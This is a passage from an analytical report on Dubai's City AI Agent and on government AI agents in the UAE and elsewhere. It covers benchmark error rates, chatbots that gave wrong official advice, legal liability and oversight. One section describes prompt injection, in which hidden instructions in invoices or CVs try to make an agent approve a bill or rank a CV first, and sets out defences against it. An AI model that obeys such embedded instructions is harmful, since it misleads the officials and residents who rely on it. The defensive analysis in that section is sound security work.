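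The projects include architecture, animation and graphic design, so the index is a poor guide to how well an agent would process leave requests. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, also point out that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A tenancy registration is much simpler than an architectural model, but it may depend on a landlord who doesn't reply. The index is most useful to Dubai for showing how quickly scores have risen, because any error rate from 2026 could be out of date by the time the City AI Agent opens to the public.

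*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tests AI systems on work closer to that of the 93 agents. The researchers work for Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records. In their 555 tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records, and has to follow the business's rules. Sixteen AI systems completed between 64% and 84% of the tasks correctly. The best one, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.5% over three rounds but passed only 78.2% of the tasks in all three.

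In one run, an agent put a customer's $15.50 purchase through twice. Its reply was fine, and it passed the automatic checks on its actions and their order. The error showed only in the final records, where the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Dubai could similarly miss a double payment if it judged agents by their messages to residents.

On tasks with explicit limits, these systems avoided the forbidden actions in 91% of runs but did everything correctly in only 67%. The records and customers were invented, and the systems did not include the strongest models available in December, so Dubai's agents could do better.

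Government work also has to follow the right procedure. An official who makes the correct decision but doesn't tell the applicant about a deadline has still made a mistake. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored the result and the procedure separately for 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including government benefits. Across seven models, 69% of the 840 runs reached the right result, but only 14% both reached it and followed every required step.

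The gap was wider for government benefits. Of 140 runs, 118 ended with the right result, but only six of those also followed the full procedure. A department that looked only at the final records would have counted the other 112 as successes.

The 4% success rate on benefits does not predict how Dubai's agents will perform, because the tasks follow American rules, one missed requirement was enough to fail a run, and the models were older or weaker than the best now available. An AI judge also made many of the grading decisions. It agreed with a human expert on 88% of a set of runs that the researchers had used to develop it, so some of the reported failures may be wrong. But even if half of those failures were wrong, the agents would still have skipped required steps in a large share of the cases they appeared to complete.

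Phone calls add another source of error. In *τ-Voice*, a set of 278 customer-service tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% in text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% even with clear audio. Newer voice agents may have closed much of this gap. Digital Dubai should still test its AI contact centre with real callers' accents and background noise, because a good result in the DubaiAI app would not show that the phone service works.

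### Official information that was wrong

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to explain the city's rules to business owners. It was part of MyCity, a project to bring city services together online. In 2024 journalists found that the chatbot told employers they could take part of their workers' tips and told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. It also got the minimum wage wrong, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

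Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, had known of the danger. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that he mentioned a lawsuit over wrong advice from an Air Canada chatbot at a panel discussion and said, "That can't happen to government." The city kept its chatbot running after the errors became public. It improved some answers, appeared to restrict the questions the chatbot would take, and warned users not to treat the answers as legal advice. Because the chatbot was meant to advise business owners about the rules, that warning left them little reason to use it.

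A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city had removed it by 4 February 2026, nearly two years after the first reports. It had cost roughly half a million dollars. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* put spending on all of MyCity, which included the chatbot, at $100 million and found the project poorly managed. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that the city still uses AI elsewhere, including in sensors that analyse traffic.

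The models behind MyCity's chatbot are now old, but researchers found similar errors in current products before the American elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes how researchers asked seven AI services common questions from Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline.

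Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT in one in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that the nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the ordinary website.

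Voting rules are a good comparison for Dubai's services because they depend on the place and date, and an outdated web page can look as convincing as a current one. The City AI Agent should have an advantage if the departments keep an up-to-date catalogue of their services for it. OpenAI says in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it took a similar approach in October by connecting ChatGPT to voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with election officials and keeps up to date.

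An agent with the wrong deadline could do more harm than these chatbots, because it might submit a resident's application too late.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Someone may be able to mislead an agent deliberately without breaking into a government system. For example, a supplier could add an instruction to an invoice, in white text on a white background, to treat the bill as already approved. An accountant wouldn't see it, but the software that extracts text from the file would pass it to the AI model along with everything else, and the model might follow it. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

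This weakness arises because a language model receives the office's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one long piece of text. Developers train the model to follow the instructions and treat the invoice as information, but unusual wording can sometimes override that training.

Payments are the obvious target, but the same trick could work wherever an agent reads a document from an outsider. In the human resources department's recruitment trials, for example, a candidate could hide an instruction in a CV to rank that CV first. The instruction can also work in visible text, for instance in the middle of a 40-page attachment that no official will read in full.

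The first standard defence is to give each agent only as much freedom to act as its task requires. Yu and colleagues cite this principle, which OWASP, a software security organisation, calls "least agency". For example, if the agent that reads invoices has no permission to change a supplier's bank details, an instruction in an invoice cannot make it do so.

Developers can also keep the document away from the agent that acts. One model, with no access to other systems, reads the invoice and fills in a short form with the order number, quantity, price and total. Ordinary software rejects anything that doesn't fit, such as a sentence in the box for the total. A second agent then works only from the form, so it cannot follow instructions hidden in the invoice.

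This method stops commands in the hidden text, but the text could still cause the first model to enter a false quantity or a different bank account, and both would be valid numbers. The office therefore still needs three-way matching, and the software has to check the bank account against the supplier list in GRP.

Turning each page into an image before the agent reads it would remove text that people cannot see. But the agent would then have to read words in an image, which is one of the weak points Kelly and colleagues found. An office could have the agent read both versions and send the invoice to an official if the two readings differ.

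The last defence is an official's approval before each payment. The approval screen should take the supplier's name, account number and amount directly from the payment record, because the hidden text may have influenced the agent's summary.

CXBench used a control of this kind. The agent could only prepare a draft, and separate software submitted it after the simulated customer had confirmed the details. This prevents the agent from submitting something the customer never saw, but it does not make the agent follow the rest of the procedure more reliably. CXBench also compared this setup with direct submission for one model. With the checks on submission itself excluded, the success rates were 21% and 18%, too close to show a real difference.

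Dubai's officials have not said which of these defences the 93 agents use. Publishing the general design would let outside specialists look for gaps, and it would reveal little to attackers because the methods are well known.

### Arabic and other languages

Official documents in Dubai are often in Arabic, much of its business takes place in English, and many residents are more comfortable in Hindi, Urdu, Malayalam, Tagalog or another language. An agent that works well in English could still serve a large part of the city badly.

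The American voting test offers some evidence on this, but only for Spanish. When asked questions in Spanish about voting, the AI services refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. When the Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15% of those citations led to a page in Spanish, so many users could not easily check the answers. Spanish is one of the best-supported languages in AI, so the gap is a worrying sign for smaller languages. However, the cause may be specific to election questions, and the results can't be used to estimate the rate for Arabic in Dubai.

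Arabic adds further difficulties. Rules and forms are written in formal Arabic, but a resident who phones will probably speak a Gulf, Egyptian or Levantine dialect. The same Arabic name can appear in English as Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed, so an agent that matches records by name may treat one man as two people or confuse two different men. Matching by identity number avoids this problem when both records contain the number.

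Translation can also change a legal condition. If the agent writes "the tenant must renew" where the rule means "the tenant may renew", its advice will be wrong even though its English is perfect. For important rules, the departments should approve one translation for the agent to use, instead of having it translate the rule again for each resident.

The reports on Digital Dubai's AI contact centre give no accuracy figures for any language. Digital Dubai could have native speakers phrase 500 typical requests in each language the way people really speak it, then test the contact centre on them. That would usually be enough to distinguish a 95% success rate from a 90% one, but too few to distinguish 99% from 98% reliably, so services where mistakes have serious consequences need a larger test.

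### Whether officials would do better

Human officials misread forms, forget deadlines and give different answers to the same question, so an agent that makes fewer mistakes would be an improvement even if it still makes thousands. Anyone who demands an error-free agent is asking for more than residents now get from officials.

*Humanity's First Exam* gives the argument some support. People correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in its final set, a lower share than the best models got right on a single try across the full test. But they had only pen and paper, while an accountant in an office has a calculator, past invoices and a colleague to ask.

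People and models failed at different things, which is the more useful finding for Dubai. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, but they were good at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where models struggled. An official may therefore catch errors that a second AI model would miss, so departments could have people check the scanned documents.

A shared agent's mistakes spread further than one official's. But developers can correct the agent everywhere at once, while a department has to retrain its staff one by one.

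Dubai could find out which is better by assigning each of several thousand incoming invoices at random to an agent, an official, or an agent whose work an official checks. Random assignment would give all three groups a similar mix of easy and difficult cases. Experienced reviewers would then work out the correct result for each invoice without knowing who had handled it.

A comparison of agents with officials should include the cost of their errors as well as the number. For example, officials might make 20 errors per 1,000 invoices at an average cost of Dh100, or Dh2,000 in total. If an agent made five errors on the same number of invoices at Dh1,000 each, they would cost Dh5,000. For services to residents, reviewers should also count people who missed a deadline or wrongly lost a permit, since a price in dirhams would understate the harm.

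Dubai gave no error rates or test results for the 93 agents when it launched them, and it has not published a comparison with officials' work. If Digital Dubai publishes results, it should include the sample size. For example, finding no errors in 3,000 randomly chosen tasks would only show, with about 95% confidence, that the true error rate was below roughly one in 1,000. At 34 million tasks a year, that could still mean almost 34,000 errors.

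## Law, responsibility and appeal

Some of these errors will cost residents money or a permit, and those residents will need to know who must put the errors right. Dubai does not appear to have a law specifically for AI agents in its departments. Two older Dubai laws bind the departments whatever software they use. The federal laws that give individuals the clearest rights do not cover those departments, and Dubai's documents on AI are policies and guidance.

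### Dubai's own laws

The Government of Dubai's *Law No. (9) of 2022 Regulating the Provision of Digital Services* (2022), the more important of the two for the City AI Agent, covers services that government entities provide through websites, apps and similar channels, which would include an agent in the DubaiNow app. It does not mention AI, and it does not require an official to approve what the software does or an entity to explain an individual decision.

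Its rules cover how entities run a service. They must publish clear procedures, keep the service's data and documents for as long as other laws require, and have ways to audit documents, payments and fees. They must also offer each service in Arabic and English, and help people who cannot use digital channels, without charging them extra. That duty would matter if AI agents replaced employees who answer the phone.

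The Government of Dubai's *Law No. (26) of 2015 Regulating Data Dissemination and Exchange* (2015) requires departments to classify their data and exchange the part that counts as "shared data". *An Update on the Dubai Data Law* (Saleem, 2016) describes sharing as the law's primary aim. Services must also rely on certain official registers as their only trusted source, so if there is a register of addresses, an agent should take an address from it rather than from an old form.

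Two articles limit the sharing. Article 13 requires entities to protect the confidentiality of customer data that is "legally protected", which depends on other laws. Article 15 makes the data a government asset and allows its use only for "its intended purposes", so its effect depends largely on how broadly officials describe a purpose. For example, almost any department could use a resident's address if she gave it for "government services", but the parking office could not if she gave it for "tenancy registration".

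Neither law requires departments to store data inside the UAE, but the Dubai Electronic Security Center's standards, which Law No. 9 makes binding, may require it. According to the Dubai Media Office, a shared AI platform that 27 government entities have used ensures "full data sovereignty for Dubai". The phrase could mean that the servers are in Dubai, or only that Dubai keeps legal control of data that a foreign company processes elsewhere.

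### Federal laws that leave out Dubai's departments

Article 18 of the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) lets people object to automated decisions, with some exceptions, and requires a human to review such a decision on request. Other articles restrict transfers of data abroad and let people complain to the UAE Data Office. But Article 2 exempts government data, government entities that control or process personal data, and data held by security and judicial authorities. A resident therefore cannot use Article 18 against a Dubai department whose software rejects her application.

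How the law applies to companies is less clear. Its definition of an "establishment" includes companies owned by a federal or local government, so a government-owned company may have duties that a department does not. A private supplier running an agent would normally have to follow the rules for data processors, but the exemption for government data may apply. The official English text does not define government data.

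Even for private companies, the law has been slow to take effect. It came into force in January 2022, and the Cabinet was supposed to issue detailed regulations by March of that year. It had still not done so when the law firm Al Tamimi published *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* (2026). Companies will have six months to comply once the regulations are issued.

On 8 December 2026, 20 days after Sheikh Hamdan approved the City AI Agent, the federal government announced a law on AI in federal entities. It is in effect a law on agents. Al Bayan reported that it covers AI that can choose its own course of action or carry out procedures through other systems, but not software that only writes text, analyses information or makes suggestions.

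The new law lets federal entities use such systems without first amending every other law, but they must assess the risks before and during use. They must also set the level of human oversight according to the risk and how independently the system acts. An official need not approve every action, but AI may not exercise a power that involves discretion. It may only analyse such a case and recommend a decision, as Al Amir (2026) explains in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. On this reading, an agent could renew a permit when the conditions are fixed, but an official would have to decide whether hardship justifies cancelling a fine.

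Federal entities must also tell people when AI played a substantial part in preparing a decision that affects them legally, unless secrecy or security prevents it. They keep their existing rights to object and appeal, but the reports mention no new ones. The Cabinet has yet to issue the detailed rules.

The law reportedly covers federal entities, their committees, and the organisations and people who carry out government tasks for them. Dubai's departments are not listed, though the law might apply to any federal work they do. A single conversation with the City AI Agent could then fall under two sets of rules. Residence visas are a federal matter and parking permits a local one, so a resident who asked for both might have a right to know if AI had prepared the visa decision, but not if it had prepared the permit decision.

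### Policies and principles

Dubai launched its AI Policy for Government Entities in April 2025, and it applies to all the emirate's departments. The Dubai Media Office listed the policy's principles as explainability, human-centricity, interoperability and proactive regulation. In its announcement, the office mentioned no penalties, no list of decisions that need an official's approval and no route of appeal. The policy may well bind officials as an internal instruction, but a resident probably could not sue over a breach of a principle as broad as human-centricity.

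Smart Dubai's older *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics* is explicitly guidance. It covers fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability, and includes a tool for developers to assess their own systems. *Smart Dubai AI Ethics Principles and Guidelines*, a summary in the online database GCC LexAI, adds that accountability for results should not lie with the AI system. *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued by the national government, stresses human judgment and oversight, but the law firm Latham & Watkins describes it as non-binding.

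| Subject | Binding on Dubai's departments | Dubai or UAE guidance and policy | Federal laws that leave them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | No general rule in the two Dubai laws | Human-centricity and human oversight | Oversight that matches the risk; human review of automated decisions on request |
| Explanation | Clear information about each service's procedure | Explainability | Notice that AI played a substantial part in a decision |
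| Logging | Keep documents and data; audit payments and fees | Accountability | Companies keep records of how they process personal data |
| Sharing between entities | Exchange shared data; use it only for its intended purposes | Interoperability | AI systems get data only for an authorised purpose |
| Storage in the UAE | No rule in the two laws; security standards may contain one | No specific rule announced | Limits on transfers of personal data abroad |

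### What "clear powers" could mean

Al Mansoori of Digital Dubai has promised that AI will act "within clear powers", but Al Bayan's report of his remarks does not define those powers. The published laws and principles do not define them either. Law No. 9 regulates the service as a whole, and the 2025 policy's announced principles are too general to determine whether an agent may, for example, cancel a tenancy.

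In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* reported experts' warnings that the UAE's governance frameworks had to develop from policy documents into operational controls. For example, a control for parking permits could allow the agent to move a permit on the date the resident approved, but forbid it to cancel the permit, pay a fine or change the date.

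The software can enforce a rule like that, and a court can apply it. If the agent moved the permit on another date, it exceeded its powers, and the court could establish that without examining the AI model. Without a published limit, the resident and the department would first have to argue about what the agent was allowed to do.

### A parking fine

Suppose the agent applies to move the resident's parking permit on 24 February, although she told it she would move from Deira to Al Barsha on 1 March. That evening she parks outside her building in Deira as usual and gets a fine of Dh150 (an invented amount).

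*Wakil*, the word for "agent" in the system's Arabic name, is also the legal term for someone who holds a power of attorney. A human *wakil* who ignored instructions could owe compensation to the person who appointed them. Software has no money and cannot be a party to a lawsuit, so anyone seeking compensation for an AI agent's actions has to claim against an organisation.

The organisation might use two articles of Law No. 9 of 2022 in its defence. Article 8 treats a step that a customer takes through a digital channel as if she had taken it in person, but the law does not specify whether an agent's step counts as hers. If it counts, the application is as valid as one signed at a counter, though that alone would not make the mistake her fault.

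Article 7 matters more because it frees an entity from liability for damage that results from customers' failure to meet their obligations, and makes those customers solely responsible. Customers must, among other things, keep their data up to date and follow the entity's approved rules for the service. If those rules told customers to check every application before the agent submitted it, the entity could argue that any error they missed was their own failure. The City AI Agent's terms of use will therefore need as much scrutiny as its software.

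| What caused the fine | Who would probably answer for it |
|---|---|
| She typed the wrong date | The resident, under Article 7 |
| The agent's plan showed the wrong date and she approved it | Open to dispute |
| She approved 1 March, but the agent applied for 24 February | The entity that runs the agent |
| The agent applied for 1 March, but the parking office's system changed the permit early | The parking office |

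These are interpretations of a law written before the agent existed, and a court could disagree. In the second case, her defence is stronger if the plan showed the date in small print among 20 others than if she confirmed it on a separate screen.

If a supplier's model were at fault, the supplier would be involved too. Law No. 9 allows entities to outsource digital services under an agreement that sets out both sides' rights and obligations. The government could recover money from the supplier under that agreement, but the resident is not a party to it and should not have to sue the supplier over a parking fine. Dubai has since issued a separate law on outsourcing government services, which Thomson Reuters' *UAE Legal Developments* (2026) lists among the year's changes. The new law may affect how the parties divide the cost.

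### Where she can complain

The quickest way to get a parking fine cancelled is to ask the parking office. Someone who doesn't know which office to contact can use the 04 complaints platform. Digital Dubai presents that platform and will probably build the City AI Agent, so it could end up handling complaints about its own product.

Law No. 9 requires entities to let customers comment and report how satisfied they are, but it does not create a committee to hear appeals. The data law gives her some recourse if the agent relied on an outdated record or shared her information improperly, because its supervisory body can investigate complaints about entities' compliance. However, the law does not guarantee her compensation. She cannot turn to the UAE Data Office, because the federal data protection law exempts the department.

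The remaining option is to go to court. Under Law No. 3 of 1996 and its amendments, a claimant against the Dubai government generally has to submit the claim to its Legal Affairs Department first, and can go to the Dubai Courts if the two sides do not settle. The federal Civil Transactions Law contains the general rules on compensation. A new version replaced the 1985 law on 1 June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New UAE Civil Transactions Law Updates Requirements for Corporate Practice* (2026). Chambers' *UAE Civil Transactions Law* notes that the new version keeps many established principles but changes how compensation is assessed, so older judgments may be a poor guide to how much a claimant could receive.

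Hardly anyone would do this for Dh150. If the same fault led to fines for 5,000 residents, they would lose Dh750,000 in total, but each claim would still be too small to be worth the trouble. Dubai could solve this by refunding such fines immediately and letting the parking office, Digital Dubai and the supplier decide among themselves who bears the cost. When one resident proves that a fault in the shared software caused her fine, Digital Dubai should search for everyone else it affected.

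### What she would have to prove

To prove her case, she would need four records: her original message with its date, the plan she approved, the application the agent submitted, and the parking office's log of when the permit changed. Together they would show at which step the date changed from 1 March to 24 February. She would not need the agent's version number, though it would help investigators find other victims.

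Under Article 9 of Law No. 9, electronic records keep the value as evidence that other laws give them, so the lack of paper should not defeat her claim. It is less certain that all four records exist. The duty to keep "data and documents" clearly covers the application, but it may not cover the agent's draft plan or its instructions to another system, because the law does not mention them.

Getting the records may also be difficult, since the government holds three of the four. The federal data protection law would let her ask a company, but not a Dubai department, about its automated decisions. Local entities can draw on the UAE government's federal guide, *A Guide to Access Government Information*, when they set their own procedures, but this is much weaker than a right to her file.

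Digital Dubai could avoid most of this by sending her copies of the approved plan and every application the agent submits. The copies should go somewhere she can still reach if she loses access to the app. If the official log is missing, the fairest rule would be to accept her account, because the government chose the software and was responsible for keeping the log.

### Surveillance and independent oversight

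A completed house move would leave a file listing the resident's old and new addresses, her landlord's name, her car and the dates of her move. Such a file could also be useful to the police. In 2026 Sheikh Hamdan approved a "Digital Twin System" for Dubai Police to improve "smart surveillance", starting with a pilot of 150 cameras, the Dubai Media Office reported. The office said the system was meant to support security operations and improve monitoring, analysis and response.

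Officials have not announced any link between the police system and the City AI Agent, but the published law does little to rule one out. The federal data protection law exempts data that security authorities hold, and the data law's "intended purposes" could be broad enough to include policing. Dubai could address this by requiring a court order before police open an agent's files and by publishing the number of requests each year. NxtBI and the workforce productivity system need similar limits on reuse.

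Critics also point to the UAE's record. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in 2016 that someone had sent the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor links to spyware sold only to governments, and it named the UAE government as the likely operator. The case suggests why some residents might hesitate to give one system access to records of their dealings with every department. It did not involve data from public services, so it is not evidence that officials misuse such data.

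The formal arrangements for independent oversight are also weak. The new federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority takes over the UAE Data Office and promotes a unified digital government that uses agents. Its chairman is Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*. A regulator with both jobs may find it awkward to stop a project it is supposed to encourage. Al Tamimi also noted that it was unclear whether the authority would have enforcement powers.

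Dubai also has no obvious independent regulator that a resident can turn to before going to court. Digital Dubai helps set the rules under Law No. 9 and can exempt an entity from any of them on request, in coordination with two other government bodies. Sheikh Hamdan, who approved the City AI Agent, sets the penalties under the data law by resolution as chairman of the Executive Council. These arrangements don't prove that anyone will ignore a complaint.

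The UAE government's *Data protection laws* describes the 2021 law as an "integrated framework" that protects individuals' privacy. That description is reasonable for companies, but the law's exemptions make it misleading for government services. Other laws reach further. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in UAE* lists privacy provisions in the constitution and in the criminal, cybercrime and telecommunications laws. An official who leaked a resident's file might well be prosecuted, but that would not give the resident a way to see the file or have a human reconsider a decision.

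People in the UAE are asking similar questions. In October the columnist Nidal Al Tunaiji asked in Al Bayan, which belongs to Dubai's government media group, who would review an algorithm's decision and who would be responsible if it was wrong.

### The rules in the European Union

A resident fined in the same way by a city in the European Union (EU) would have more options, mostly because the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, applies to public bodies as well as companies. She could ask the city for the personal data it held about her, complain to an independent data protection authority and seek compensation in court.

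Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. National law can permit them, but only with safeguards. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 22 may therefore still apply when an official at a public body routinely accepts an AI agent's recommendations. Dubai's published rules contain no equivalent of Article 22.

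The EU's AI Act has banned a few practices, including some kinds of social scoring, since February 2025, but its stricter duties do not apply yet. These duties, which include human oversight and logging, cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's entitlement to essential public benefits. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's Council and Parliament approved a postponement in June, according to Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner* (2026). An agent that only moved parking permits would probably not be high-risk anyway.

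Compensation is also complicated in Europe, where the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025. Claims outside data protection and product liability therefore still depend largely on each country's law. The UAE's federal law of December is ahead of the postponed EU rules in one respect, because it deals specifically with agents in government. Dubai could adopt that law's duty to disclose AI's role and its ban on discretionary decisions by AI before the City AI Agent opens. It could also add the right to human review that federal law already gives people dealing with companies.

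## AI agents in Abu Dhabi, the federal government and other countries

The UAE's federal government launched its first four AI agents in May 2026, six months before Dubai launched its 93. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, was already handling residents' requests through AI in 2025. Ukraine, the United Kingdom and Albania have also worked on AI for public services. Dubai could learn from all of them when it builds the City AI Agent, although most of the published numbers come from governments reporting their own success.

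### The federal programme

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed, as Prime Minister, announced a plan to move 50% of federal government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the aim was "autonomous execution and decision-making", and he said AI could already run a series of actions "without human intervention". The government will assess ministers and directors general on how well and how fast they adopt the technology.

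The first four agents, which the government launched at a retreat on 20 May, sound much less autonomous. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026) describes what each one does:

- The procurement agent helps purchasing teams find suppliers and speeds up their procedures.
- The tax auditing agent helps to verify data and review tax files.
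- The "customer happiness" agent finds information for the employees who answer the public.
- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technical teams fix faults.

None of them appears to deal with residents directly or decide cases alone. This is a sensible way to start, because an employee can catch a wrong answer before it reaches the public.

The number of agents is a poor measure of progress here too. The minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, who runs the programme, said at the same retreat that his ministry alone had about 140 AI assistants, according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026). Dubai has 93 agents for 85 entities. The ministry is unlikely to be more than 100 times as automated as the average Dubai entity, so the two governments are probably counting different things.

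Al Gergawi also presented the training programme for 80,000 federal employees. The training will count towards promotions, appointments and appraisals, and the goal is for them to have the productive capacity of 800,000 people. He cited studies in which AI raised productivity by more than 40% in some sectors, but a gain of 40% would only make 80,000 people as productive as 112,000. Users in the largest British Copilot trial reported saving 26 minutes a day, which is about 5% of an eight-hour day. The tenfold goal is not credible unless the government explains where the rest of the gain would come from.

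In August the programme turned to policymaking, forecasting and the monitoring of government performance. More than 100 officials attended a workshop on this work. It follows the principle "human leads, AI enables", a phrase that ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) attributes to Huda Al Hashimi, deputy minister of cabinet affairs for strategic affairs. *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026), from Middle East AI News, a newsletter written with the help of AI, suggests that using agents for executive decisions may test the principle.

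The principle is hard to reconcile with the language used in April, and it is as vague as "Humans in Charge", the theme of Dubai's human resources forum. The government could still claim that a human leads if an agent rejected 500 applications a day and an official had the option of looking at any of them later. The December law on AI in federal entities is firmer because it reserves discretionary decisions for officials.

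### Shared technology and the November partners

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for the programme and a shared platform called FedAI, where federal entities can build and run agents. According to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), entities will be able to share their agents, which should lower costs. At least 90% of the AI models and systems should run inside secure government infrastructure. The article does not specify which systems could run outside it.

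FedAI provides models and a place to run them but, unlike Dubai's GRP, doesn't provide the records, so a ministry that builds an invoice agent on it still has to connect the agent to its own accounts. Al Hammadi reports in *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* that the platform will offer commercial models and open-source ones on government-controlled servers, and that officials can add new models later. That should make it easier to replace a supplier whose model performs badly or becomes too expensive.

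Two days after the Cabinet meeting, Sheikh Hamdan announced the first 17 companies and organisations to join FedAI (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). The government announced nine training partners the same day. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) lists them as Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, ai71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) also names Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle among the 17, so the two groups together contain fewer than 26 partners.

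Faisal also describes an "Agent Control Tower", in which AI systems and human reviewers would continuously audit the agents. It would be the programme's most important safeguard if it works as described. However, the article appeared on a small technology website, and the Cabinet's summary of the strategy does not mention the tower.

### What 50% means

Officials have not published a formula for the 50% target. They have described it as half of "sectors, services and operations" and as half of "operations, services and procedures". At the May retreat, Al Gergawi gave separate goals of 50% for internal operations and 50% for public services. That version is stricter, because a government that automated only its internal operations would miss the second goal.

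The result also depends on whether officials count services or requests. Suppose a ministry with ten services receives one million requests a year. Two of the services get 450,000 requests each, and the other eight get 12,500 each.

| Services that the ministry moves to agents | Share of services | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| The two largest | 20% | 90% |
| Five of the small ones | 50% | About 6% |

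The ministry would meet a target based on the number of services by converting five that hardly anyone uses, but not by converting only the two that matter most. The officials who run the programme seem aware of this. When they asked entities in June to choose their first projects, the criteria included the number of transactions and of people who would benefit.

It is also unclear how much of a service an agent has to do. If it checks one document in a ten-step passport renewal, the service might count as fully converted, one-tenth converted or not converted at all. The wording of the goal has become easier to satisfy. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), from May, describes the goal as models that can make decisions "independently". By November the Cabinet wanted models "supported by Agentic AI", a description that would fit the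 four assistants from May.

Al Hammadi reports that a self-assessment will help determine whether a system qualifies as agentic. Each entity's team also sets targets and indicators for its transformation, according to the Dubai Media Office. Since the same people's appraisals depend on adoption, they have an incentive to count doubtful cases as agentic. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court have gone further and promised 75% AI agent deployment, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. An independent auditor could verify the count by checking a random sample of the converted services.

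Some of the other targets cannot be taken literally. The strategy aims to improve the "quality and accuracy" of government work by 90%. If 80% of decisions are correct today, a 90% increase would make 152% of them correct. The target makes more sense as a 90% cut in errors, which in this example would mean going from 20 wrong decisions in 100 to two. To show that it had achieved this, the government would have to publish how many decisions are wrong now.

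### What the federal government had delivered by December

The programme's first real deadline came in September. In June, more than 300 people from 50 federal entities attended a workshop, according to Aletihad's *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities* (2026). The organisers gave each entity 90 days to choose, design and launch at least one service or operation that uses agents, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government*.

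The requirement for finishing the sprint is less clear. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* reports that each entity had to complete a full launch, but the last of the three phases it describes produces only application requirements and "initial execution plans". An entity could therefore complete all three phases without putting a working agent into use.

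Counting from Aletihad's report of 10 June, the 90 days ended on 8 September. The next day, Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) described the results of the programme's first phase as training, a survey of government work and a list of priorities. Ministers also reviewed the projects that entities had submitted, which the government would launch "in the coming phase". Some of the 50 entities may have launched an agent on time, but the official account does not report that any did.

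If the two-year period began in April, almost a third of it had passed by early December. By then the federal government had launched four agents for its employees, started training, chosen a first group of services to convert, approved a strategy and a platform, and announced a law. This is a lot of preparation for eight months, but the official announcements do not include the share of services or operations already converted, or any error rates, hours saved or costs for the four agents. Dubai has published no measured results for its 93 agents either, but those had been running for less than a month, compared with more than six months for the four federal agents.

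### Mira and the City AI Agent

The federal government also plans its own version of the City AI Agent. It unveiled Mira, a personal assistant for government services, on 23 November, five days after Sheikh Hamdan approved Dubai's system. People will be able to say in their own language what they need, and Mira will find the right government entity, gather the information the government already holds and prepare the documents.

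Mira, unlike the City AI Agent, has a timetable. It will start in March 2027 with services for residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare, and should cover all UAE government services by the end of that year, according to Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*. On 30 November, Emirates 24|7's *UAE’s AI-powered government assistant ‘Mira’* (2026) reported on a workshop to speed up government entities' preparations. The nine months between the first services and the last leave little time to learn from mistakes. Starting with residency and passports is also difficult, because an error could stop someone from travelling.

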